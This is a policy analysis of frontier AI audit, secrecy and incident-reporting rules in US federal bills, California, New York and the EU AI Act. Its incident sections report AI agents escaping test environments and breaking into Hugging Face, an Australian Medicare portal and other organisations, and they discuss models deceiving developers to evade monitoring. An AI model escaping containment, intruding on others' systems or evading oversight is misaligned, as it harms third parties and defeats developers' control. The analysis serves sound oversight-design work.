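The June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have created a new kind of private body, the *independent verification organisation*. CAISI would license these bodies and could revoke a licence if one lost its independence, used obsolete methods or broke the rules. Large developers would have to hire one and give it sufficient access to company materials. The organisation would report to CAISI and to any state attorney general who chose to receive its reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* puts CAISI's authorised budget at $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, plus income from fees.

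Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, calls the auditors "state-licensed", but CAISI is a federal body. He is right that the draft stopped short of licensing models, since it relied on private audits and gave no agency a veto over release. DLA Piper notes that the audit and transparency duties would also have expired after three years, along with the freeze on state laws. Companies might have had only a few audits before Congress had to decide whether to continue them.

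In July, the FRONTIER Act proposed moving the licensing power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. Every large developer would need a yearly compliance audit. Very large ones would also have to retain a verification organisation that could see unredacted records and assessments at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to inform the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

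This division fits the difficulty of the two jobs, because assessing adequacy requires deeper access and rarer skills. However, the sponsors' summary mentions materials, records and assessments, but not use of the model. A verifier that can read every test result but cannot run its own tests still depends on the developer's choice of tests, so the bill should also give it access to the model.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and it would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. A register would help a company or regulator find an auditor with a clean record, but neither bill would by itself require a frontier developer to be audited.

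### Would the auditors be independent?

The developer normally chooses and pays the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage securities paid credit rating agencies to rate them, and many of the securities that received top ratings later failed. This conflict of interest could be worse in frontier AI because there are so few customers. An auditor with five clients of equal size would lose a fifth of its income if one left after an unwelcome report.

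The federal proposals address this only partly. Besides the threat of losing a licence, the FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on how independent the verifiers are from the AI industry. These reports may help legislators see a trend, but they would come too late to correct a particular audit.

The June draft would also have made verification organisations immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. Without some protection, the most careful firms might refuse the work, because one catastrophe could cost far more than any auditor is worth. But complete immunity removes a strong reason to be careful. Protecting auditors from liability for honest mistakes, but not for reckless ones, would keep more of that incentive.

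Changing who chooses the auditor would probably do more. Developers could pay fees into a common fund, and the government could assign each company an auditor for a few years at a time. A company could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest but could not choose a more lenient one. Officials could use this power to favour or punish particular companies, so the law would need clear rules for assigning auditors and a right of appeal.

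### Are there enough experts?

As an illustration, if six developers each had two audits a year, and each audit took ten specialists two months, the work would occupy 20 people full time, not counting the officials who would license the auditors and read their reports. That is about half the size of the AI Office's safety team. These specialists could earn more by working for the developers, so the June draft let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal government scale. Higher pay would help CAISI recruit, but some of the recruits would come from the auditors it was supposed to supervise.

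Outside testers can also cause harm. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports Anthropic's account of how Claude broke into three organisations during cyber tests. Irregular, a testing partner, had misconfigured the environment, which gave Claude access to the real internet instead of a simulation. The UK institute noticed its own agents' activity from traffic leaving its network and contained it within about an hour. A licence should therefore cover how an evaluator isolates and monitors a model, as well as how well it designs tests.

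This does not make outside evaluation a bad idea, since developers have made similar mistakes in their own tests. But it does suggest starting with a few well-prepared evaluators, because giving dozens of new firms access at once would create more places from which a model could escape or be stolen.

### What would they audit against?

AI auditors have no rules for catastrophic risk comparable to the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors use to check a company's accounts. If a company writes in its framework only that it "may consider" a pause when a model becomes dangerous, an Illinois auditor could hardly find it in breach for releasing the model without pausing.

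The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks and set rules for verification organisations. This would give auditors more to check when they assess compliance. The adequacy standard is harder to apply, because the bill defines an acceptable level of mitigation as one that ensures a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

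Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year and could contribute to a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. If the annual chance of that catastrophe is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion a year and the model passes, but at one in 100 the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. No current test can distinguish those two probabilities for an event that has never happened. The result would depend on the verifier's judgment and on how it valued human lives, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

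A private verifier is also a strange choice to decide whether the benefits to a company and its customers justify a risk to everyone else. Legislators or a public authority should make that decision, using evidence from the verifier. The verifier could report how far the safeguards reduced a particular danger, how it tested them, and how confident it was. The public authority would then have to defend the level of risk it accepted.

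Compliance audits are worth starting without waiting for this. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether it ran them before release, and whether its published summary matches the results. These are factual questions, and in Illinois someone other than the developer will answer them for the first time. But it would be unwise to protect companies from lawsuits for passing a compliance audit, as SB 813 did for certification. A company could then write an undemanding framework, follow it perfectly, and use the audit to defend itself against the people its model had harmed.

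## What may be kept secret, and which governments share it

An auditor can compare a developer's published summary with its full test results, but the public usually has only the summary, and the developer may have redacted details from it. Governments also keep most of what companies send them confidential. California and New York allow but do not require their officials to share some of it with other governments.

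### Why companies and governments keep secrets

A trade secret loses its legal protection once it becomes public, so nobody can undo a mistaken disclosure. A full test report might reveal how a company trained its model to use software tools, and competitors could then copy the method. A description of who can reach the model's weights, and through which systems, would help someone steal them.

Publishing test details can be more dangerous than publishing trade secrets. If a report on a biological weapons test includes the questions and the model's correct answers, someone could use it as instructions. Incident reports may contain users' private conversations or the names of junior staff. CAISI's testers may draw on classified intelligence about foreign hackers, and publishing it would show those hackers what the United States knows about them.

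Secrecy can also make companies more candid. A company that expects its report to become public will have lawyers go over every sentence. If it trusts the recipient to keep the report secret, it may describe a failure it does not yet understand.

Outsiders cannot check a redacted claim. If a company reports on a pathogen test but blacks out its model's score and its own danger threshold, readers learn only that the company considers the result acceptable. They cannot tell whether it removed the numbers to protect the test or because the model came within a point of the threshold.

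Governments may also lack information that other governments hold. CAISI might find in a voluntary test that a model can escape from a widely used type of test environment. A month later, the AI Office might receive a report that another company's model had escaped in the same way. Each would know of only one strange event, but an official with both reports could warn every developer that uses the software. If governments do not share such reports, officials may first hear of an incident from the press.

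### What a developer may redact

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, allows a developer to remove information from a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, unless the description would itself reveal too much, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. The EU requires companies to keep their compliance documents for ten years, according to CSIS.

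The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same redaction rule. Neither state requires the developer to send officials the full version. California's attorney general could argue that an over-redacted framework does not comply with the law, but would first need a reason to examine what was redacted.

SB 53 does not require developers to publish risk assessments of models they use internally, even in redacted form. An analysis from the California Legislature shows that lawmakers removed that requirement. Developers instead send the state confidential summaries. A company may use a model for months before releasing it, and the public has no right to learn what risks the company found during that time.

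Some lawyers think California's law protects companies too little. Martinez, writing for a business law review, objects that developers may redact only the documents they publish, not those they send to the state. She also warns that the law could force a company to reveal information it had promised a business partner to keep confidential. The concern is reasonable, but the state requires little detail. An incident report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, whether it involved internal use of a frontier model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A company can usually provide these without revealing a partner's secrets.

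### Public-records requests

Under public-records laws, anyone can ask a government office for its documents. SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of risks from internal use, and whistleblower reports from these laws. The legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

That is a good reason while a weakness remains unfixed, but the exemption has no end date. A report on a flaw that the company fixed years ago, in a model nobody uses any more, would still be exempt. California could keep exempting new reports and reconsider each exemption after, say, three years.

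New York also exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from its public-records law. The exemption still applies when the state's AI office passes a report to another government body. But New York cannot control another state's or country's law, so a report sent there could become easier to obtain.

### Article 78 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Office can request full documents, so Article 78 mainly restricts what officials do with them. The Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act must protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and the integrity of investigations. Officials may request only data they strictly need, and they must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose.

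The deletion rule reduces the damage from a theft, but it could remove evidence that becomes important later. For example, an odd test result from 2026 may seem unimportant until a similar model causes harm in 2028. Providers must keep their own records for ten years, so the AI Office could ask for a deleted document again, but only if an official remembered that it existed.

Article 78 does not completely prevent public access to documents, because people can request them from the Commission under a separate 2001 EU regulation. The Commission may refuse a request in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. California's exemption does not include this public-interest test.

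### Public and official versions in the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, a developer could redact the published versions of many documents but would have to send the Under Secretary of Commerce the full text. This would fix the main weakness in the state rules, because an official could compare the two versions without first opening an investigation.

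The bill would also let developers redact more than California does, because it adds "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the permitted grounds. A safety framework mostly describes such mechanisms, so a developer could use this ground to black out most of it. The bill does not expressly require these redactions to be necessary, though the Under Secretary could set standards for justifying them.

The rule is stricter for the adequacy assessments that very large developers must obtain, which they could redact only as far as "reasonably necessary". The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had chosen to receive the reports, could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seemed too broad. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide. Researchers and journalists could not request a review, and nobody could use the procedure to challenge redactions in a safety framework.

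The bill is unclear about whether the Under Secretary gets the full yearly compliance audit. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the US attorney general only a redacted report, but the general rule on redactions seems to entitle the Under Secretary to the full one. Congress should require the full report, because an official who sees only the public version can do little more than any member of the public.

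The bill exempts adequacy assessments and their supporting materials from public-records requests under the federal Freedom of Information Act, but it has no matching exemption for incident reports or unredacted frameworks. Those would depend on the Act's general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information, which might not cover every detail useful to an attacker.

### Where one test report could go

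Suppose that in March 2027 a developer finishes a 200-page report on an unreleased model that its engineers already use. The model evaded the company's monitoring in 3 of 50 trials designed to provoke evasion. The developer would not have to report these trials as a critical safety incident, because the states exclude deception that a test was designed to provoke. The table shows who could still receive the report under current law.

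| From | To | What the law says |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | California and New York | Requires a summary of the internal-use assessment, not the full report |
| California | CAISI | Silent on internal-use summaries; allows incident and whistleblower reports |
| New York | CAISI, California or the AI Office | Allows the summary to go to "other governmental entities", which probably include foreign ones |
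| Developer | CAISI | Allows it, if the developer agrees |
| CAISI | A state or the AI Office | Forbids disclosure of trade secrets unless another law authorises it |
| Developer | AI Office | Requires it on request, if the Act covers the model |
| AI Office | National authorities in the EU | Allows it |
| AI Office | CAISI | Allows it only under a confidentiality arrangement |

In AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies may receive incident and whistleblower reports. That clause does not mention summaries of internal-use risks, and elsewhere the law limits access to them to staff with a specific need to know. A cautious official would probably not send a summary to CAISI, although CAISI's testers may be the people best able to interpret it. Adding the summaries to the sharing clause would solve the problem.

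CAISI has less freedom to share information with the states. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. A developer could consent to sharing in its testing agreement, but it has little reason to do so if a state could use the information to sue it.

Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. CAISI tests models by agreement and does not regulate them, so lawyers could dispute whether it qualifies as a regulatory authority. CAISI could also have difficulty sharing information with the Commission, because export controls like those the United States used on two Anthropic models in June might cover technical details in a test report.

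### Copies for state attorneys general

Both federal proposals would give states more information. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* says state attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports as well as all audit and assessment reports. The FRONTIER Act would keep this choice and add summaries of risks from internal use. For example, Ohio's attorney general could receive reports that now go only to California.

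It is unclear whether the states would receive adequacy assessments in full. One clause lets them opt in to receiving the complete reports that verifiers send to the Under Secretary. Another requires developers to send the states a redacted copy, and a third limits access to unredacted material to the Under Secretary and the US attorney general. The Under Secretary might have to resolve this by regulation.

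Full copies would help states most but would also increase the risk of a leak. If 30 states each held a copy, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 26 percent (1 − 0.99^30). The bill's exemption from the federal Freedom of Information Act would not cover copies held by states, so keeping the report secret would also depend on up to 30 state public-records laws. A better balance would be to give every state a redacted copy and let it see the full report on request, for a stated reason.

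### Whistleblowers as an exception to secrecy

Employees of AI companies usually promise in their contracts to keep company information confidential. Whistleblower laws override that promise when an employee reports certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger to certain people.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues in similar roles with authority to investigate. It does not cover reports to the press or the AI Office.

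The new rules therefore cover a biologist who runs a company's weapons tests, but probably not a software engineer who happens to see the results. California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer if she reports a violation, but a company that follows a lenient safety framework may create a serious danger without violating anything. The new rules don't cover contractors either, because the legislature removed them from the bill, according to its own analysis. This is a significant gap if outside specialists carry out the most sensitive tests.

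Covered employees have fairly strong protection. If an employee shows that reporting a problem contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to whoever made the report. Every quarter, they must share the reports with their directors and officers, except any who are accused in them.

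Whistleblower protection was removed from New York's RAISE Act, but this matters less because the state's general labour law already protects employees, former employees and many contractors who report legal violations or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In that respect, an engineer in New York may be better protected than one in California. But the general law does not require an AI company to set up an anonymous reporting channel.

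Illinois kept whistleblower protection in its frontier law. That protection starts a year before the audits, so employees may be the state's best source of inside information in 2027.

The EU protects whistleblowers mainly through its 2019 whistleblowing directive, which covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. The Code of Practice adds only basic examples of good practice, but CSIS calls the directive quite strict. It protects contractors as well as employees, and it even protects people who go public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. None of the American frontier laws discussed here clearly goes that far. However, most frontier developers are headquartered in the United States, and it is uncertain how much an EU country's law based on the directive could help an engineer fired in San Francisco.

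The June federal draft would have protected employees and independent contractors who reported violations of federal AI law, with double back pay for those who suffered retaliation. The FRONTIER Act has no such section. It would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but an employee who did so would have to rely on other laws for protection if the company found out.

### Ways to share less than everything

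A secure reading room lets examiners see a full document without taking a copy. The FRONTIER Act would allow developers to make compliance auditors read sensitive records on company premises and to limit the notes they take. This protects against theft, but an auditor without notes may struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes. The bill has better terms for the licensed verifiers of very large developers. Companies would have to tailor restrictions on them narrowly, and the verifiers would have to describe any material limit on their access in their reports. The same terms would suit compliance auditors. CAISI could also run a reading room for state and European officials, if developers consented.

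Aggregate statistics protect secrets well but may reveal too little. California will produce yearly incident summaries from January 2027, and New York from 2028. Both states must anonymise and aggregate the data. There are so few frontier developers that if a summary listed one loss of control, people could immediately start guessing which company was involved. Merging categories to prevent this would make the figures less useful.

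NASA has a more informative system for aviation. Since 1976 it has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and others, and it publishes accounts of them without identifying details. It is harder to keep an AI company anonymous when there are only half a dozen, but once the developer had fixed the problem, an office could still explain what failed and how to prevent it. Readers might guess the company's name without learning anything that would help them attack it.

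An auditor with access to the full report could also sign a statement that every redaction had a permitted reason and that the redacted results supported the published conclusion. The FRONTIER Act already gives compliance auditors unredacted versions of published documents and requires the lead auditor to certify the audit, so Congress would need to add only a short clause on redactions. The statement would be only as reliable as the auditor was independent, but readers would learn more from it than from a redaction alone.

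Developers could publish a *cryptographic hash* of each unredacted report. This is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the string. The hash would reveal almost nothing about the report's contents. If an attorney general demanded the report four years later, anyone with the file could recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had not rewritten the report.

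## Which incidents must be reported

The American laws require developers to report a *critical safety incident*, and the EU's AI Act requires them to report a *serious incident*. Most of the events these terms cover involve harm that has already happened. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers. It is doubtful that any American frontier law then in force required their developer to report it.

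### What counts as an incident

California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if this causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by a frontier model to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

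California's law counts a theft of weights or a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a foreign spy copied a company's best model, the company would not have to tell the state until somebody used the copy to hurt a person, and it might never find out that this had happened. A small injury, such as a broken wrist, is enough. But if a model escaped its developer's control and stole $900 million without injuring anyone, the loss would fall below the billion-dollar threshold for catastrophic risk, and the developer would have to report it only if the deception clause applied.

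SB 53 also has a second definition, for its whistleblower rules, under which a theft of weights counts if it leads to property loss. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) quotes that definition as if it governed reports to the state. The reporting duty uses a narrower one, so the paper's criticism that California waits for harm is, if anything, too mild.

The New York State Senate's amended RAISE Act repeats California's four kinds almost word for word, including the injury condition. In the Senate's text of the first version, a safety incident only had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and its list of incidents began with a model acting autonomously. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the old definition as tied to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion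 dollars in damage, but developers had to report evidence that such harm had become more likely, without waiting for it to happen.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, removes the injury condition from both clauses, so any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count, as would any loss of control. The spy's access would have to be reported from the first day, but so would that of an engineer who opened the wrong folder by mistake. Neither the bill nor the two state laws define "loss of control", so the Under Secretary of Commerce would probably have to explain whether the term covers an agent that sends one unauthorised email.

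The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. The term covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The table shows how much the choice of definition affects which incidents must be reported.

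| Event | California and New York | FRONTIER Act (July bill) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a frontier model's weights, with no injuries | Not reportable | Reportable | Only if one of the four results follows |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, with no injuries | Not reportable, unless another clause applies | Reportable | Only if one of the four results follows |
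| A model under normal control contributes to one user's death | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |
| A model's output breaches a law protecting fundamental rights | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |
| A model deceives its developer in ordinary use and shows a much greater catastrophic risk | Reportable | Reportable | Only if one of the four results follows |

The European definition covers many more kinds of harm, but it is worse at catching warning signs. It is also hard to apply. Gomez and colleagues point out that before a company can report a breach of fundamental rights, it has to list every relevant obligation in EU law, decide what would breach each one, and find evidence of such breaches in its own data.

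### Deadlines and when they start

| Rule | Ordinary deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief |
| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | 72 hours | The developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief |
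| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |
| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The provider becomes aware that its model was involved |

The Code gives providers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a theft of weights. They have ten days after a death and 15 days after other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A disruption such as a power cut may need to be reported sooner than a death because officials might still be able to limit it. A company may also need time to find out whether its model had anything to do with a death.

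Sidhu and colleagues give similar reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days, which come from Article 73 of the Act and apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Those reports go to national authorities, not the AI Office. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), no EU body has a mandate to combine the two sets of reports or publish them.

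Under the California and New York laws and the federal bill, a developer has only 24 hours to warn the police or another suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Illinois's ordinary reporting deadline will be 72 hours, like New York's.

In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the bill's sponsor presented the shorter deadline as a key improvement on California's law. It is an improvement, and the "reasonable belief" test matters just as much, because a company cannot delay its report by leaving an internal inquiry unfinished. But New York's law covers the same few kinds of event as California's.

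All these deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly may discover one months late and still report on time. The reporting form in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) covers the same few details as California's. Both forms must include the date of the incident, but neither state requires the form to include the date the developer discovered it, which officials need to tell whether a report was late.

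### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Agents running on the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. More than 700 agents joined the attack, according to ECO. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the attack began during an evaluation on 9 July, and Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that customer models and datasets were unaffected. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July.

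If the clock starts on 20 July, the rules give these results.

| Rule | Report due | In force in July 2026? | Definition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 4 August | Yes | Doubtful |
| New York | 23 July | No | Doubtful, for the same reasons |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach | 25 July | Yes, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone | Arguable |
| EU Code, serious harm to property | 4 August | Yes | Only if the damage was serious |
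| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | No, it was only a bill | Yes, as a loss of control |

California's was the only American frontier law in force. Nobody has reported a death or injury, which rules out the clauses on weights and loss of control, and the known damage is far below a billion dollars, so only the clause on deception might apply. The test was meant to measure hacking, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably does not apply. However, breaking through a barrier may not count as deceiving the person who built it. California's attorney general could argue that hundreds of agents working together without permission had hidden their conduct from OpenAI, but would then have to show that this revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state would also have to show that the models took more than 10^26 operations to train, and OpenAI has not published how many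 they took.

The incident would more clearly have been reportable under the FRONTIER Act, because agents attacking an outside company against their developer's wishes is a clear loss of control. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July, which happened to be the day its deadline for reporting the incident would have expired.

In the EU, the five-day deadline fits the event best. But the Code only fills in the details of the Act's reporting duty, and a company could argue that a break-in with no lasting damage is not a serious incident under the Act, even if it was a serious security breach. The date also matters, because the five-day limit ended on 25 July, eight days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines, while the 15-day limit ended two days after the Commission gained that power.

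Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before making them public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). OpenAI therefore told them at most 11 days after it identified its agents, which would have met a 15-day limit. It may also have met the five-day limit, but the officials did not say when they first heard, or whether a private briefing counted as a formal report.

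Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs and found three in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems through weak passwords and unprotected entry points. California's definition fits these incidents even less well than it fits OpenAI's, since nothing suggests that Claude was trying to deceive Anthropic. A reporting period that starts on discovery may never start if the company doesn't look for incidents. Without its review, Anthropic might never have discovered these intrusions.

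### Does the AI Act cover a test?

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that legal experts think the Act does not apply to the summer's incidents because of this exclusion. A Commission official disagrees, saying the Act does apply if an escape affects the EU market.

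The experts' reading fits the Act's wording better. The exclusion depends on whether the model has reached the market, and a model that escapes before anyone has offered it to customers has not. The exception for real-world testing gives the Commission little support. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose in order to gather data, which describes a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool rather than an agent that has escaped from a laboratory.

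The Commission's reading is easier to defend as policy. Legislators presumably excluded research because a model in a laboratory cannot hurt the public, and that reason no longer applies once the model attacks a real company. Without this reading, a developer could keep its strongest models in testing for a year and avoid reporting anything they did. But under this reading the Act applies only after a model escapes, so a company would have to report the break-in but would not have had to secure the test beforehand. The broader theory from Bloomberg's sources, based on a failure to assess risk during internal research, would cover that earlier mistake, but it conflicts more directly with the research exclusion.

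The exclusion for work before release gives little protection to a company that tests a model it already sells in the EU. The Commission would benefit from finding out which model was running in each incident, because a case about a model already on sale would be much easier to win.

### What the Commission did not know

Punto Informatico reports that on 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told a meeting of the Commission's scientific experts about losses of control at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic. The targets in these incidents included websites in Europe, Australia and the United States.

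The AI Office sent specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, after its general requests in August. A Commission spokesperson quoted by Uuk said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek article based on Bloomberg's reporting, says the Commission contacted the companies in October. ECO's date of 6 November is more reliable because it comes from Virkkunen herself.

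Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said this was because companies, and not only these two, sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Her account does not contradict what officials said in July, since they were talking about the two incidents then in the news.

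If a supervisor has to ask how many incidents there were, its reporting system is not providing that information. One possible reason is that companies discover incidents late. Another is the definition of a serious incident, because a company that judged an escape harmless could conclude that it had nothing to report. The Act covers only serious incidents, and Article 55 requires companies to report them "without undue delay" but sets no fixed period. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* overstates this duty when it says companies must report any incidents to the EU immediately.

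Better monitoring inside companies would help, but outsiders will always find some incidents first. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. California and New York let members of the public report critical safety incidents. Hugging Face could have written to California's Office of Emergency Services on 16 July, four days before OpenAI knew it was responsible. However, the office must review only the reports from developers and may ignore the rest.

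### The Australian Medicare portal

Another of OpenAI's incidents involved an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. That is too slow for a 72-hour or five-day limit, and would meet a 15-day limit only if OpenAI learned of the incident on or after 26 August.

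Probably none of those limits applied. *A pragmatic classification framework* found that in May 2026 only the EU and California required reports specifically about AI incidents. California's law is not limited to harm inside the state, but without an injury the incident would have had to meet the law's deception clause, and the report would have gone to California authorities. On the Commission official's reading of the AI Act, an escape with effects only in Australia would not have affected the EU market.

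Even the FRONTIER Act would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The company would have had to inform the Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and Australia would have depended on the US government to pass on the information. California's law, New York's law and the federal reporting rules also don't require a developer to warn the organisation its model has attacked. This seems the most urgent omission, because the people who run a health portal can change passwords and check patient records, which an office in Washington cannot do. Requiring developers to notify the owner of any system their agents have entered without permission would be a very small burden and would work across borders without a treaty.

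### Near misses and small incidents that add up

Gomez and colleagues studied which incidents reporting rules tend to miss. They drew on rules from public health, finance and aviation to design eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They then examined when, and on what evidence, the criteria would have triggered an alarm in ten incidents. Five incidents called for an international response and two for a lower-level alert. The criteria excluded the other three. One of these was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, even though the researchers had labelled it a near miss.

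The exercise tested the researchers' own criteria on incidents they chose, so it cannot show how often the existing laws fail. They base their criticism of the laws mainly on a comparison with rules in other fields, and that comparison supports it well. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires developers to report near misses, apart from California's deception clause, and neither requires them to add up small incidents with a common cause.

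The example for reporting near misses comes from public health, where countries must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads. Gomez and colleagues would treat AI incidents the same way when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the cause and the result. A theft of model weights meets these conditions, because the developer sees the theft but not what the thief does next. So does a model in public use helping someone with a biological weapon, because the developer might see the conversation but never learn what the person made.

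SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the damage from "a single incident", which makes it unclear how to treat many small, related incidents. Suppose criminals use the same flaw in a model for 600 separate thefts of $2 million each. The total is $1.2 billion, but if each theft is its own incident, none comes close to the threshold. Sidhu and colleagues list the question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many among the field's unsolved problems. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks and other financial firms must combine related computer incidents that share a root cause and then compare the total with the reporting thresholds.

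Gomez and colleagues apply this idea to the sexual deepfakes that people made with xAI's Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. They rate a single image at 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale and the whole pattern at 4 or 5. But elsewhere in the paper they say that, by the scale's own descriptions, the deepfakes did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm. Adding up incidents therefore helps only if the scale can measure the harm, and theirs has no good way to measure humiliation or distress.

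Some harms do not occur as distinct incidents. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of its weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A law would require a report every week or never, depending on whether it counted this as an incident. Gomez and colleagues suggest a method that banks use for fraud, which is to agree on what to count, measure the normal rate, and report abnormal changes. A rise from 0.07 to 0.10 percent would mean over 200,000 more people and would give the AI Office a reason to ask what had changed in the model. The rise would not prove that the model was the cause, because the company's mix of users might also have changed.

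The main objection to reporting near misses is the number of reports. In the UK's cyber tests in July, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, the 140,000 runs that Anthropic reviewed would have produced about 11,500 reports. The comparison is crude, since most evaluations give an agent far less opportunity to misbehave, but a safety team of 38 people could not read even a tenth of them carefully.

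Legislators could deal with this by separating events according to whether the model got out. Developers would have to report a theft of weights, or an agent's entry into somebody else's system, within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. They could list the number and causes of the escapes they contained in a table, attached to the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers already send California every three months. Officials could then ask about any figure that looked odd. They would also routinely receive the number of incidents, which the Commission had to request in November.

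## What evidence lets a government step in

An official who sees an odd figure in a company's incident table can ask what happened. Fining the company, or making it change or withdraw a model, requires stronger evidence. The table below lists the main powers in existing law and in the FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What officials must show | Who bears the burden | Reviewing court |
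|---|---|---|---|
| Question (EU, Article 91) | They need the information to assess compliance | Commission, which must state its legal basis and purpose | EU Court of Justice |
| Fine for breaking the developer's own framework (California) | The developer did not do what it promised | State attorney general | California courts |
| The same fine (FRONTIER Act) | The same | US attorney general, or a state one who has opted in | Federal courts |
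| Fine (EU, Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | Commission | EU Court of Justice, which can change the amount |
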